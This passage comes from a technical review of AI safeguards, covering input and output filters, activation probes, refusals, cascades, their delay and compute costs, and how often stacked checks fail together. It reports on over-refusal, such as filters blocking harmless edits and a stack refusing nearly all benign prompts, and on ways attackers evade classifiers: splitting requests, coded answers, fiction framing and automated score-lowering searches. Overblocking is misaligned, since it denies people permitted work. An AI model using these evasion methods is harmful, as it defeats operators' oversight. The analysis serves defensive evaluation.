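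Gemini and GPT Image reacted mainly to the instruction, but they still blocked about a fifth of requests to hide the disturbing part of an unsafe picture, even though such edits make the picture safer. The safe pictures came from sensitive categories such as violence and politics, which probably raised the false positive rates. On a separate set of pictures without such themes, Gemini blocked 3.6 per cent of harmless edits.

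The hosted Qwen service shows how a check that considers only the picture can block harmless requests. The same model running locally blocked nothing, so the blocks must come from the service around it. Yang and colleagues attribute them to basic text filtering, but their figures suggest a check on the picture instead. The service blocked 11 to 12 per cent of requests with an unsafe picture, whatever the instruction was, and about 2 per cent of those with a safe picture. A user who wanted to blur a wound was almost as likely to get an error as one who wanted to make it worse. The check might examine the upload or the edited result, since an unsafe picture usually remains unsafe after a neutral edit. The upload is more likely, because requests to hide the unsafe content were blocked at nearly the same rate.

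Text input checks can also wrongly flag some dialects more often than others. Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, had a language model rewrite 2,400 harmless image prompts in five varieties of English. NSFW-T, an open text classifier, wrongly flagged 15.6 per cent of the prompts in Standard American English, 32.4 per cent in African American Vernacular English and 43.8 per cent in Chicano English. The rate barely changed for Indian English and fell for Jamaican English, so unfamiliar text alone doesn't explain the increase. Random typos that altered the prompts by a similar amount didn't explain it either. OpenAI's moderation service, which received the same prompts as text, wrongly flagged only 0.2 per cent of those in Standard American English, but it caught just 30 per cent of harmful prompts.

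Kim and colleagues found that dialect had little effect on the image generator. A check on the finished picture would therefore treat most of these users alike, which favours checking late. But they also removed the gap by retraining the filter on equal amounts of each dialect, so the fault lay in the training data and an operator can fix it without moving the check.

The generator's own refusals vary with the wording of the request, how cautious the system prompt is and, as Zhang and colleagues showed, whether a picture is attached. Output checks depend on how the result looks or sounds, so they may block a medical illustration because it resembles gore. Even OutGuard, which was trained with labels on the answers, was too strict with harmless questions that sound alarming.

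These results don't support a ranking of the placements, because rates vary more within each placement than they plausibly could between placements. False positive rates at the input range from 0.2 to 44 per cent in a single study, refusal rates for one harmless task range from about 3 to 70 per cent, and the two image generators with only an output check blocked 2 and 36 per cent of the same prompts. A check's placement affects which harmless requests it blocks more than how many it blocks.

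### Who bears the error and what they can do about it

The people an input check wrongly blocks are often those with the most reason to handle sensitive material, including moderators, teachers and anyone who wants to blur a violent photograph before sharing it. They can't reword a blocked photograph as they could a prompt, and they may not learn that a safety check was involved. *UniSAFE* (2026) separates system refusals, which return an error or nothing, from model refusals, in which the model explains in words that it won't help. The hosted Qwen service returned its blocks as error 404, the code for a missing page.

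A refusal in words is easier to contest because the user can reply to it, but rephrasing also works on some filters. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), a test of AI tools for designing interactive stories, reports that GPT Image 2 refused to draw a map for a game about escaping from a mental hospital, and that Claude Fable 5's safety filter wrongly flagged four harmless creative prompts as prohibited cyber content. Sometimes repeating a prompt was enough, and sometimes the researchers had to add that the content was fictional. This helps honest users, but anyone can claim to be writing fiction, so a check that lets prompts through on that basis is also easier to evade.

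Rephrasing harmless prompts can also give users a different picture from the one they wanted. When Cheng and colleagues had a language model rewrite harmless prompts about illegal activities, the refusal rate on the DALL-E 3 website fell from 74 to 3 per cent, but only 44 per cent of the rewritten prompts kept their original meaning. For harmless prompts about sexual content, 66 per cent did.

A user whose picture or video fails an output check can try again, and this may help because the generator starts from different random noise. But the user has little control over the feature that caused the block, and each attempt may count towards a quota, as it did for the Veo user.

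Mistaken flags matter most when they affect the account as well as the request. Alongside its new classifier, OpenAI introduced warnings in ChatGPT for people who try to find child sexual abuse material. Newsroom America reports that the company removes the flagged conversation and pauses access for 24 hours, and that it can close the account or report the user to the authorities after repeated violations. A user who is reported by mistake cannot undo the report by rephrasing a prompt. Organisations that want to use the classifier must therefore have a way to review flagged images and report abuse to NCMEC, and ROOST's software records each decision and provides an appeals process. With a precision of 1 per cent, as in the first example, reviewers would have to clear about 110 innocent uploads for every abusive image they confirmed.

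## What each placement costs in delay and computing

Besides taking reviewers' time, an operator's checks can delay the first word or picture, slow the text or speech that follows, and increase the total computing needed. A check can have little effect on one of these and a large effect on another.

*ADTGuard* (2026) measured how much a safeguard on streamed text delayed the first token and each later one, but not how much computing it used. With a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the safeguard increased the wait for the first token from 104 milliseconds to 127, and the time for each later token from 19 milliseconds to about 21. Few users would notice either change, but over a reply of 1,024 tokens the delays added 2.4 seconds to the original 19.3, or about 12 per cent.

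The table shows where each placement adds to the bill.

| | Wait before the first word | Slowing of the stream | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input check | Its running time, unless it runs alongside the generator | None | One run per request, minus any generation it prevents |
| Internal probe | Almost none | Almost none | Almost none |
| Refusal | None, or the time the model spends reasoning first | None | Any extra reasoning, minus the answer the model doesn't write |
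| Output filter | The whole generation, or one chunk if it checks in chunks | None if it keeps up | One run per answer or per chunk |

Refusal can add delay even though it needs no extra component. If the generator writes 200 tokens, at 19 milliseconds each, to reason about a policy before it answers, the user waits almost four seconds longer for the first visible word.

### Checks that run alongside the generator

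An input check can run before the generator or at the same time. Writer, a company that sells AI tools to businesses, describes both options in its product documentation. If they run at the same time, the system holds the reply until the check finishes, so the user waits only for the slower of the two. The generator does some work on requests that the check blocks, but this waste is small when few requests are harmful.

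The check can be quick. The guard in *Protect* (2025) takes a median of 65 milliseconds to label text and 107 milliseconds to label an image. It generates its explanation after the label, so the system can act on the label without waiting for the explanation.

An output filter can check the start of an answer while the generator writes the rest. The Amazon Web Services documentation page *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two modes. In the default mode, the service holds each chunk of text until the filter has scanned it. In the other, it sends text immediately and stops if the filter finds a problem, so there is no delay, but the user may read something harmful before it stops.

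Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, reduce the delay without showing unchecked text. Their guard checks one sentence while the generator writes the next, and the user sees only sentences that have passed. If a reply has n chunks, each taking time c to write and time g to check, the reply finishes later by about

g + (n − 1) × max(0, g − c)

In a simulation based on average replies of 160 tokens, split into 16 chunks, each check took 36 milliseconds. Stopping the generator for every check would add 16 × 36 = 576 milliseconds. Running the checks in parallel added only 36 milliseconds at speeds up to 160 tokens a second, because each chunk took longer to write than to check. At 320 tokens a second, each chunk took slightly less time to write than to check, so the delay rose to about 100 milliseconds.

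*Predict, Don't React* (2026) applies the same condition to checks on every token, so the guard keeps up if it decides in less time than the generator needs for one token. When the generator takes 19 milliseconds per token, a guard that takes 36 milliseconds is too slow to check every token but easily fast enough to check every sentence.

These figures leave out the user's wait for the first complete chunk and the computing needed to run the guard repeatedly. At 40 tokens a second, a ten-token chunk takes 250 milliseconds to write and another 36 to check, whereas an unfiltered reply would start after about 25. The operator also has to run the guard 16 times instead of once, even if the user never notices the extra runs. Stopping harmful replies early saved an average of 64 to 451 tokens each, depending on the benchmark. If one reply in 1,000 is harmful, that is less than half a token per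 reply across all traffic, so early stopping is worthwhile for safety but offsets little of the guard's computing.

### Speech and pictures

A live voice assistant cannot hold back its whole reply. Uberti and Malkani's *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* notes that people take turns in conversation within a fraction of a second. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* reports that by 2024 GPT-4o answered speech in 320 milliseconds on average.

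Checking the transcript of a spoken reply can often stop the speech before the user hears the harmful part, because the model usually writes words faster than a person can say them. The software in OpenAI's *Building Voice Agents* checks the transcript every 100 characters by default, and a person needs six or seven seconds to say that much. Early stopping works only for the words, because a check on the voice has to wait for the sound.

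Input checks on speech can come too late, because the transcript of what the user said may arrive after the model has started to reply. A developer can turn off automatic replies and check the transcript first, but then the user has to wait. OpenAI's *Voice agents* also describes a chained design, in which one model transcribes the speech, a second writes the answer and a third reads it out. The application can approve the text before the third model generates any speech, but each stage adds delay.

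The newest voice models leave less time for checks because they listen and speak continuously. The model in *An LLM Is All You Need* (2026) works in 80-millisecond frames and has to finish processing each one within that time. If an extra check raised the processing time to 90 milliseconds per frame, the system would fall 10 milliseconds further behind with every frame and be 7.5 seconds late after a minute. The operator could run the check on separate hardware, but the result might arrive after the sound has played.

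Pictures reverse the problem. Nobody reads half a picture, so the system can hold it back without spoiling anything, and a check of about a tenth of a second hardly matters if the picture took ten seconds to make. But the check can begin only when the generator has finished, so every blocked picture costs as much to make as one the user receives. If making a picture costs G, checking it costs C and the filter blocks a share b, each delivered picture costs

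(G + C) / (1 − b)

Blocking 2 per cent of generated pictures adds about 2 per cent to the computing used for each delivered picture. Blocking half doubles it, which would be a good reason to screen the prompts as well.

### Spending more only on suspicious cases

A cascade lowers the computing cost by running a cheap check on all traffic and a costlier one only on what the first finds suspicious. If the cheap check costs C₁, the costly one C₂, and the first escalates a share e of the traffic, the average cost per request is

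C = C₁ + e × C₂

Suppose a light check uses 1 unit of computing per request and a heavy check uses 50. Running the light check on every request and escalating 5 per cent to the heavy one uses an average of 1 + 0.05 × 50 = 3.5 units per request, or 7 per cent of the computing needed to run the heavy check on everything.

The saving comes with more missed harmful requests, because the second check never examines what the first one lets through. If R₁ is the share of harmful requests that the first check escalates and R₂ is the share of those that the second catches, the cascade's recall is R₁ × R₂. The table uses invented figures and sets R₂ at 95 per cent.

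| First threshold | Traffic escalated | Harmful requests escalated | Average cost | Harmful requests caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1% | 80% | 1.5 | 76% |
| Medium | 5% | 92% | 3.5 | 87% |
| Low | 20% | 98% | 11 | 93% |
| Costly check alone | – | – | 50 | 95% |

Lowering the threshold from high to medium adds 2 units and catches another 11 per cent of the harmful requests. Lowering it from medium to low adds 7.5 units and catches another 6 per cent. The first check's threshold can still be much lower than that of a check that blocks requests by itself, because a false alarm only triggers a second check. The second check delays only the escalated requests, but each of them waits for the full, computing-intensive check.

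### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's second generation of Constitutional Classifiers, published in January 2026, is a well-documented cascade. The 2025 classifiers judged requests and answers separately, and Cunningham and colleagues found that this left two weaknesses. An attacker could scatter pieces of a harmful request through a longer text so that each looked harmless, or get the model to answer in coded language that made sense only alongside the request. Such tricks also make the model less capable. Two of them reduced Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions from 74 per cent to 32 and 49 per cent. The difference between the two reduced scores suggested that attackers could find other tricks that weakened the model less.

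The researchers therefore tried a single "exchange classifier", which processes the request and then assesses the answer in that context, a few tokens at a time. It needed 50 per cent more computing than the old pair of classifiers because a larger model now processed the answers.

To reduce computing, Cunningham and colleagues put a classifier that uses about a third as much compute in front of the larger one, and escalated roughly 10 per cent of traffic. If the larger classifier uses 1 unit of compute, the cascade uses 1/3 + 0.1 = 0.43, and the first stage accounts for 77 per cent of the total, the same share they report. Most further reductions therefore had to come from the first stage, and they chose a probe on the generator's own activations. They estimate that a probe that reads every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion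 for a separate 4-billion-parameter guard.

The probe has to give a verdict at every token, but its training labels describe whole exchanges. Ordinary training would penalise it for scoring the harmless opening of a harmful exchange as harmless. The researchers averaged the scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd token could not trigger a flag, and then weighted the error at each position t by

w_t = exp(z̄_t / τ) / Σ_s exp(z̄_s / τ)

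where z̄_t is the averaged score and τ a constant. Positions with low scores count for little, so the harmless opening hardly affects training, while a confident false alarm counts heavily.

On about 7,000 recorded attack exchanges, this probe almost matched a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, though it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Combining the two worked better than either alone. In the final system, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe monitors everything and escalates about 5.5 per cent of traffic to the Haiku classifier. The verdict on those exchanges uses both scores:

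z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

Because the probe uses almost no compute, the formula gives an average compute of 0.055, about an eighth of the earlier cascade's 0.43. This also matches the reported reduction.

The table compares the four designs. A serious vulnerability is an attack that obtained answers to more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

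| | Computing (old pair = 100) | Real traffic refused | Attack attempts | Serious vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 |

The saving in computing is large and well explained, but only part of it comes from the cascade. Moving to a newer, better-optimised classifier cut the computing needed to a third. If the old pair of classifiers added about as much computing as the 2025 system, which needed 23.7 per cent more than the generator alone, the final design adds less than 1 per cent. Its refusal rate comes from a month of real traffic, during which the system recorded its verdicts without acting on them.

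There is weaker evidence that the final design is also the hardest to break. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it and found no universal jailbreak. But if it had the same rate of vulnerabilities as the two-stage cascade, 198,000 attempts would be expected to find only 1.7 vulnerabilities, with a 48 per cent chance of finding one or none. The safest reading is that the final design needs far less computing and is probably no weaker. Experts working outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools. The attack tests covered only questions about these weapons, so they provide little evidence of how such a cascade would handle harmful pictures or voices.

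### Google's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work that led Google to deploy probes in its Gemini products. The paper's probes read one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They classify only the input, which can be very long.

Long prompts are a problem because a probe has to combine the scores of many tokens into one. The simplest design averages them, but 50 harmful tokens in a prompt of 900,000 barely change the average. An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight, but the weights still add up to 1 over the whole prompt, so a lot of harmless code can outweigh a short harmful request. The MultiMax design takes the highest score instead. This finds the harmful passage but also reacts to any stray high score, and longer prompts contain more of those.

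The design they selected is a compromise. It takes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and then the highest of these averages:

score = max_t ( Σ α_j v_j / Σ α_j ), with j running from t − 9 to t

where v_j is the score of token j and α_j its learned weight. A high score now needs support from neighbouring tokens, and harmless text elsewhere can't dilute it. The researchers also had AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, search for designs. It arrived at variants of MultiMax.

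The table compares some of these probes with Gemini models instructed to classify the prompt. All figures are percentages. The weighted error also includes other tests and counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

| | Short ordinary prompts flagged | Long ordinary prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Attacks rewritten as stories missed | Weighted error |
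|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3 | 0.7 | 8.6 | 6.1 | 20.7 | 2.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2 | 0.2 | 16.0 | 13.4 | 33.9 | 2.21 |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts | 0.6 | 1.2 | 9.4 | 1.3 | 35.5 | 2.38 |
| AlphaEvolve probe | 0.1 | 1.7 | 9.7 | 4.8 | 27.6 | 2.53 |
| Selected probe | 0.7 | 1.2 | 8.6 | 3.0 | 42.5 | 2.64 |
| Attention probe | 0.3 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 87.9 | 43.4 | 3.53 |
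| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.7 | 0.2 | 11.4 | 55.4 | 41.8 | 3.71 |
| MultiMax probe | 0.3 | 7.8 | 15.3 | 0.4 | 44.8 | 5.35 |
| Averaging probe | 1.1 | 0.5 | 13.7 | 99.1 | 47.6 | 6.18 |

Training an attention probe on long prompts also solved the length problem but took 22 times as much computing. The selected probe did nearly as well after training only on short prompts.

Kramár and colleagues estimate that a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as a prompted Gemini model. In their results, both Flash and Pro have a lower weighted error than any probe, although they state in places that their best probes are more accurate than the language models. The error bars are wide enough that it is fairer to call the probes and the models comparable, except on the rewritten attacks, where the selected probe missed twice as many as Flash.

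The best results came from a cascade with two thresholds. The probe passes prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends the rest to Flash. Unlike the probe in Anthropic's system, this one can block a prompt without the classifier being run. The cascade had a slightly lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars overlap. The paper gives the share of prompts sent to Flash as 8 per cent in one place and about 3 per cent in another. Because the probe adds almost no cost, a fiftieth of the cost implies a share of 2 per cent, unless the prompts sent to Flash were shorter than average.

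### Does a guard have to reason?

Probes don't require a second model. An operator that needs one, for example because it can't access the generator's activations, can still save a great deal of time and computing by choosing a guard that doesn't write out its reasoning. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (July 2026) introduces ResponseGuard, a 2-billion-parameter model that reads the request, the answer and any image in one pass and returns a probability of harm. The paper compares it with the 3-billion-parameter version of GuardReasoner-VL, which writes about 238 tokens before its verdict. Both were trained on the same 123,000 examples, but ResponseGuard was trained without the reasoning.

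On one graphics card, ResponseGuard took 68 milliseconds per verdict and the reasoning guard took 10.1 seconds, about 150 times as long. An image adds 88 milliseconds. If it adds the same to both guards, the reasoning guard takes about 65 times as long on requests with images.

| F1 | ResponseGuard | Reasoning guard |
|---|---|---|
| Answers, all | 77.3 | 76.6 |
| Answers, text only | 79.7 | 78.8 |
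| Answers, with images | 71.6 | 71.2 |
| Requests, all | 75.9 | 78.7 |
| Requests, text only | 77.8 | 78.7 |
| Requests, harmful-image set | 65.5 | 70.9 |
| Requests, second image set | 82.4 | 86.5 |

ResponseGuard leads its rival on answers by less than a point, and a shorter-reasoning version of that rival comes within 0.2 points, so it is safer to call ResponseGuard as good than better. The guards also start from different base models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. In a second, more direct experiment, the reasoning guard wrote new reasoning for the same input. Its verdict changed in only 2.5 per cent of text cases and 7.8 per cent of image cases, so the particular reasoning it wrote usually made no difference.

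The paper attributes both guards' weakness on images to their vision encoders, which stayed frozen during training. ResponseGuard's precision fell from 82 per cent on text to 68 per cent on images, while its recall fell much less, which may be because it couldn't reliably recognise what the images showed. Frozen encoders plausibly explain why both guards do worse on images, but they can't by themselves explain why the reasoning guard does better than ResponseGuard on image requests. Nobody has tested the explanation by training the encoders, and adding a trainable visual component brought no overall improvement.

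ResponseGuard, the single-pass guard, is fast enough to check an answer after every sentence. It stopped 95 per cent of harmful answers before they finished, typically 7 per cent of the way through, but it also interrupted 28.5 per cent of harmless ones. An operator would need a much stricter threshold, which suits ResponseGuard better than the reasoning guard. ResponseGuard's scores are spread between 0 and 1, while 99.8 per cent of the reasoning guard's are at one end or the other. When false positives were limited to 1 per cent, the reasoning guard kept only about a tenth of its recall.

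Graded scores also suit a cascade, in which a fast guard passes the cases it is least sure about to a slower reasoning guard. When ResponseGuard set aside the least certain half of its cases, its error rate on the rest fell from 17.2 to 5.5 per cent. Sending that half to the reasoning guard would take 0.07 + 0.5 × 10.1, or about 5 seconds per case on average, so a live service could escalate only a small fraction. The paper recommends saving the reasoning for requests whose intent is unclear, where the guard needs to run only once per request, and for blocks that an operator has to justify, where the explanation can come after the block.

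## Do stacked checks fail independently?

A second check is worth its delay and computing only if it catches harm that the first one misses. The usual argument for stacking checks is that their miss rates multiply, so two checks that each miss 20 per cent of harmful cases would together miss 4 per cent, and three would miss less than 1 per cent. Miss rates multiply this way only if the checks fail independently.

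### Correcting the multiplication

Let p₁ and p₂ be the miss rates of two checks on the same harmful cases. The share that both miss is

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between the misses. It is positive if the checks tend to miss the same cases and negative if each tends to catch what the other misses. The formula is exact for any two checks that judge the same cases, and simple multiplication is the special case ρ = 0. The table applies it to two checks with equal miss rates.

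| ρ | Each check misses 20% | Each check misses 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 0.04% |
| 0.1 | 5.6% | 0.24% |
| 0.3 | 8.8% | 0.63% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 1.02% |
| 1 | 20% | 2% |

Correlation raises the joint miss rate by the largest factor when the checks are good. A ρ of 0.1 raises the weaker pair's joint miss rate by less than half but multiplies the stronger pair's by six. The sixfold increase would also be very hard to notice. In a test with 400 harmful cases, the stronger pair would jointly miss about one, compared with none or, occasionally, one if the checks were independent.

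A positive correlation between the stages' errors helps a cascade, because both stages have to flag a harmful case for the cascade to catch it. If each stage alone would catch 80 per cent of harmful cases, the cascade catches 64 per cent when their errors are unrelated and about 69 per cent when ρ is 0.3. A stack benefits instead when its members miss different harmful cases.

### Why misses overlap

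Checks can miss the same cases even if they have nothing in common, simply because some cases are harder than others. Suppose half of all harmful pictures are blatant and half are subtle. Two unrelated checks each miss 5 per cent of the blatant ones and 35 per cent of the subtle ones, so each misses 20 per cent overall. Within each half their misses are independent. But the share that both miss is

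½ × 0.05² + ½ × 0.35² = 6.25 per cent

and not 4 per cent, which corresponds to a ρ of 0.14. More generally, if m₁(x) and m₂(x) are the chances that each check misses case x, and the misses are independent once the case is fixed, then

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + Cov(m₁, m₂)

The covariance is positive when the same cases are hard for both checks. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, traces this point to research on software reliability, where Eckhardt and Lee showed in 1985 that differences in difficulty are enough to make independently written programs fail together. The covariance can also be negative if each check does well on cases where the other does poorly. For example, a prompt check might do best on explicit requests, and an image check on blatant pictures that came from innocent prompts.

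Guards can also fail together because they share training data. If a collection contains few harmful sarcastic memes, or its annotators mistook them for harmless jokes, every guard trained on it is likely to pass them.

A shared encoder, such as the one Llama Guard 4 shares with the generators it protects, can have the same effect earlier. If the encoder turns a harmful picture and a harmless one into nearly the same vectors, neither model can tell them apart. An internal probe and the generator's own refusal share even more, since both depend on the same activations. But in the experiments on recognition without refusal, there were many cases where a probe detected harm and the generator answered anyway, so checks that share a representation don't always miss the same inputs.

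All of these causes produce more joint misses than multiplying the checks' individual miss rates would predict. A count of joint misses can therefore show that checks overlap, but not which cause is responsible.

### Two checks on the same pictures

OpenAI's April 2026 system card for ChatGPT Images 2.0 gives enough detail to test the multiplication rule on a real product. OpenAI ran 3,112 adversarial prompts in standard mode, and a grader, using the consensus of ten judgements, found that 685 of the pictures violated policy. For each of these, OpenAI recorded whether its prompt check would have caught it and whether its image check would have. In thinking mode, the same prompts produced so few violating pictures that OpenAI ran them again, and 464 of the combined 6,944 pictures violated policy.

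| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Violating pictures | 685 | 464 |
| Image check missed | 87 | 107 |
| Prompt check missed | 156 | 242 |
| Both missed | 27 | 58 |
| Both would miss if independent | about 20 | about 56 |
| Both would miss if overlap were complete | 87 | 107 |

The last two rows are calculated from OpenAI's counts, not reported by OpenAI: 87 × 156 / 685 is about 20, and 107 × 242 / 464 is about 56. The corresponding values of ρ are 0.08 and 0.02.

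In standard mode, the two checks tended slightly to miss the same pictures. The prompt check missed 23 per cent of all violating pictures and 31 per cent of those the image check also missed. If the checks failed independently, a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in fifteen. In thinking mode the gap was only two pictures, too small to be evidence of overlap. On this test, the two checks came close to failing independently.

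Adding the prompt check to the image check removed 60 of the 87 misses in standard mode and 49 of the 107 in thinking mode, which supports checking both the request and the finished picture. The two checks use different evidence, and a harmful prompt can be explicit when the picture is ambiguous, or the other way round.

The test has several limits. OpenAI prepared the prompts in advance, and nobody revised them after learning what the checks had blocked. An attacker who can revise prompts this way would search for cases that both checks miss, and could find much more overlap in their misses than a preset collection shows. The counts also cover only pictures that the system generated and the grader judged to violate policy. If the grader tends to misjudge the same pictures as the checks, harmful pictures that all of them miss never enter the table, which would make the checks look more independent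 than they are. Finally, the card combines all kinds of harm. Two checks that are both weak on political images, for example, would show a positive correlation in the total even if their misses were independent within every category.

OpenAI has replaced this system twice since April, with Images 2.5 in September and Images 2.6 in November (*Introducing Images 2.6*, 2026). The card for Images 2.5 reports only how many prompts led to a safe picture, a block or a violating picture, so readers can't calculate the overlap for that version. The card also includes a retest of Images 2.0 on a different set of prompts. In that test, 1.64 per cent of prompts led to a violating picture that the user would have seen, compared with 0.87 per cent in April, so the leak rate depends on the prompts as well as the system.

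### A safer generator with the same final result

The comparison between modes contains a second lesson, about the generator. In thinking mode, only 6.7 per cent of the pictures violated policy, down from 22.0 per cent in standard mode. OpenAI attributes the drop to training in safe completion. But the two checks together caught 96.1 per cent of the violating pictures in standard mode and only 87.5 per cent in thinking mode. The share of all pictures that violated policy and got past both checks was therefore

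standard mode: 22.0% × 3.9% ≈ 0.87%

thinking mode: 6.7% × 12.5% ≈ 0.84%

In thinking mode, the generator produced violating pictures about a third as often as in standard mode, but the checks missed about three times as large a share of them, so the final rate barely changed. The checks let 58 violating pictures through in thinking mode, compared with the roughly 18 they would have let through if they had kept their standard-mode recall.

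One possible explanation is that the remaining prompts were harder. Thinking mode may mostly detect and make safe the obvious prompts, which the checks would have caught anyway, leaving subtle cases that are difficult for both the generator and the checks. As with the two checks, this shared difficulty would make the generator's failures overlap with theirs.

The card doesn't establish this, and other explanations are possible. The prompt check's recall fell from 77 to 48 per cent, a much larger drop than the image check's, which went from 87 to 77. Perhaps thinking mode changes how the request is worded before the check receives it, or perhaps the prompts that still produce violating pictures in thinking mode are those whose harm is hard to detect in the text. Because OpenAI ran each prompt more than twice on average, a few prompts that were missed repeatedly may also account for many of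 the 58 misses. To help separate these possibilities, OpenAI could take the prompts that still produced violating pictures in thinking mode and look up how often the checks caught pictures from the same prompts in standard mode. If recall was already low there, these prompts were harder to catch even without thinking mode.

OpenAI's results for Images 2.5 weakly show the same pattern. The smaller model, Flare, gave a safe picture for 79.4 per cent of prompts, and the larger one, Sunburst, for 77.0 per cent. Yet Flare also let slightly more violating pictures through (1.41 per cent against 1.09), though that difference may well be noise.

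Safe completion is still useful, because the user at least gets a picture. But a common way to estimate how often violating pictures will get past an operator's filters is to multiply the filters' miss rate on an old generator's violating pictures by a new generator's lower violation rate. That estimate will probably be too low.

### Seven safeguards around a text model

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) argues that researchers have used "fail together" to mean three different things. It can mean that an attacker can accomplish the same harmful tasks against either safeguard, using a separate prompt tailored to each. It can mean that a single prompt gets past both, the case the joint miss rate formula describes. Or it can mean that an attack on the whole stack succeeds. Two safeguards may be vulnerable on exactly the same tasks while each still blocks the prompts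 that get past the other, so showing one kind of joint failure doesn't establish another.

They measured all three in August 2026 on Vicuna-7B, an open text model from 2023 with weak safety training. The seven safeguards were:

- a guard model with 8 billion parameters
- an internal probe at a middle layer and another at an early layer
- a filter for improbable text and a simpler statistic for unusual tokens
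- a system prompt that encourages refusal
- a method that runs several slightly altered copies of the prompt and follows the majority of the replies.

The researchers used an automated attack, informed by how each safeguard worked, to search for successful prompts for 100 harmful tasks. They ran it three times against each safeguard and three times against the model without safeguards.

For pairs of safeguards that didn't include the guard model, the correlation between the tasks on which the attack succeeded ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Two runs of the attack with no safeguard at all had a correlation of 0.62, and this baseline varied by 0.09 between runs. No pair exceeded the baseline by more than 0.03, so the experiment couldn't distinguish any of these pairs from two runs of the same attack. Their high correlations are therefore not strong evidence of a common weakness. Pairs with the guard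 model had correlations close to zero, mainly because it blocked nearly everything and left few successes to correlate.

When Alotaibi and Ahmed adjusted for how readily the bare model performed each task, the average correlation between the safeguards' failures fell from 0.585 to 0.171. Most of the overlap therefore came from the tasks, though this doesn't mean that the safeguards failed independently. On Llama 2, which refuses far more, the same adjustment removed only about a third of the correlation, so the tasks don't always explain as much of the overlap.

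The results for shared prompts show that a correlation can be misleading. The early-layer probe and the filter for improbable text had a correlation of exactly 1 because neither blocked any of 800 attack prompts, so every success and failure in their records came from the bare model. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend always testing the model without safeguards on the same prompts, for much the same reason that the refusal-attribution experiment separated the guard's refusals from the generator's.

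The middle-layer probe shows most clearly why figures from separate tests should not be combined. It separated ordinary harmful prompts from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.93 and blocked 89 of the 100 plain harmful requests. It blocked none of the 300 attack prompts, because the attack's search had lowered every score below the threshold. An operator that multiplied the probe's 11 per cent miss rate by those of other checks would be using a figure that does not apply when someone is trying to evade the probe.

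The guard model was much stronger, but its strength also depended on the attack method. It let through 3 per cent of the attempts from the original search and 19 per cent of those in which a language model rewrote the requests. The rewriting method had the higher success rate even though it made only about a thirtieth as many attempts.

### Attacking the assembled stack

The seven safeguards together let through 2 per cent of attacks, and the guard model alone let through 3 per cent, a difference too small to measure in this experiment. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore also attacked the other six safeguards without the guard model. The attack succeeded 57 per cent of the time against the six together, 65 per cent against the strongest of them alone and 74 per cent against the model with no safeguards. Multiplying the six separate success rates gives 14 per cent, which is far too low partly because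 each rate already includes the model's own resistance, so the multiplication counts that resistance six times.

The researchers made their own, more careful prediction by counting the tasks on which the attack had succeeded against all six safeguards when each was tested separately, which gave 47 per cent. They attribute the remaining ten-point gap to interactions between the combined safeguards. They found similar gaps, of 7 to 9 points, for four pairs of safeguards.

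There is a simpler explanation for much of this. The attack involves luck, so it fails on some tasks in one run and succeeds on them in another. Two runs that each succeed 74 per cent of the time, with a correlation of 0.62, both succeed on

0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 ≈ 67 per cent

of tasks. That is seven points below 74, although nothing is protecting the model in either run. A prediction based on separate attacks can mistake an unlucky search for protection, and this alone would produce gaps of about the size that the researchers found for pairs. Their practical advice holds in either case: an operator has to attack the assembled stack to learn how strong it is.

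The evidence for interaction is much stronger for harmless requests. Of 100 harmless prompts, 60 were refused by at least one of the seven configurations when each ran alone. The assembled stack refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused by itself. If the refusals had been independent, the total would have been 81, slightly fewer than the stack refused. The cautionary system prompt and the majority vote both change how the generator replies, so their combination can cause refusals that neither causes alone. The formula for false positives across a stack doesn't allow for this, because it treats every check as a separate gate. On another set of 400 harmless prompts, designed to test over-refusal, the stack refused 398.

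Vicuna and Llama 2 are old and small, and the guard model provided nearly all the protection, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current products. The automated grading was also noisy. One of the researchers relabelled 618 responses by hand without seeing the automated grades, and with those labels no pair exceeded the baseline. This makes the main negative result more credible.

### Rules and language-model judges

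Yang asked a similar question in October 2026 about AI agents that propose actions such as deleting a database or publishing a password. The test used 1,119 labelled actions, 560 of which should be blocked. The checks were a set of 174 fixed text patterns and four language models acting as judges.

The patterns missed 13.4 per cent of the actions that needed blocking, and one of the judges missed 10.5 per cent. If the two failed independently, 1.4 per cent of these actions would have got past both, and 1.3 per cent did. For two judges that each missed 10.5 per cent, the expected figure was 1.1 per cent, but 5.2 per cent got past both.

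To compare such results, Yang converts the joint miss rate P into an equivalent number of independent layers:

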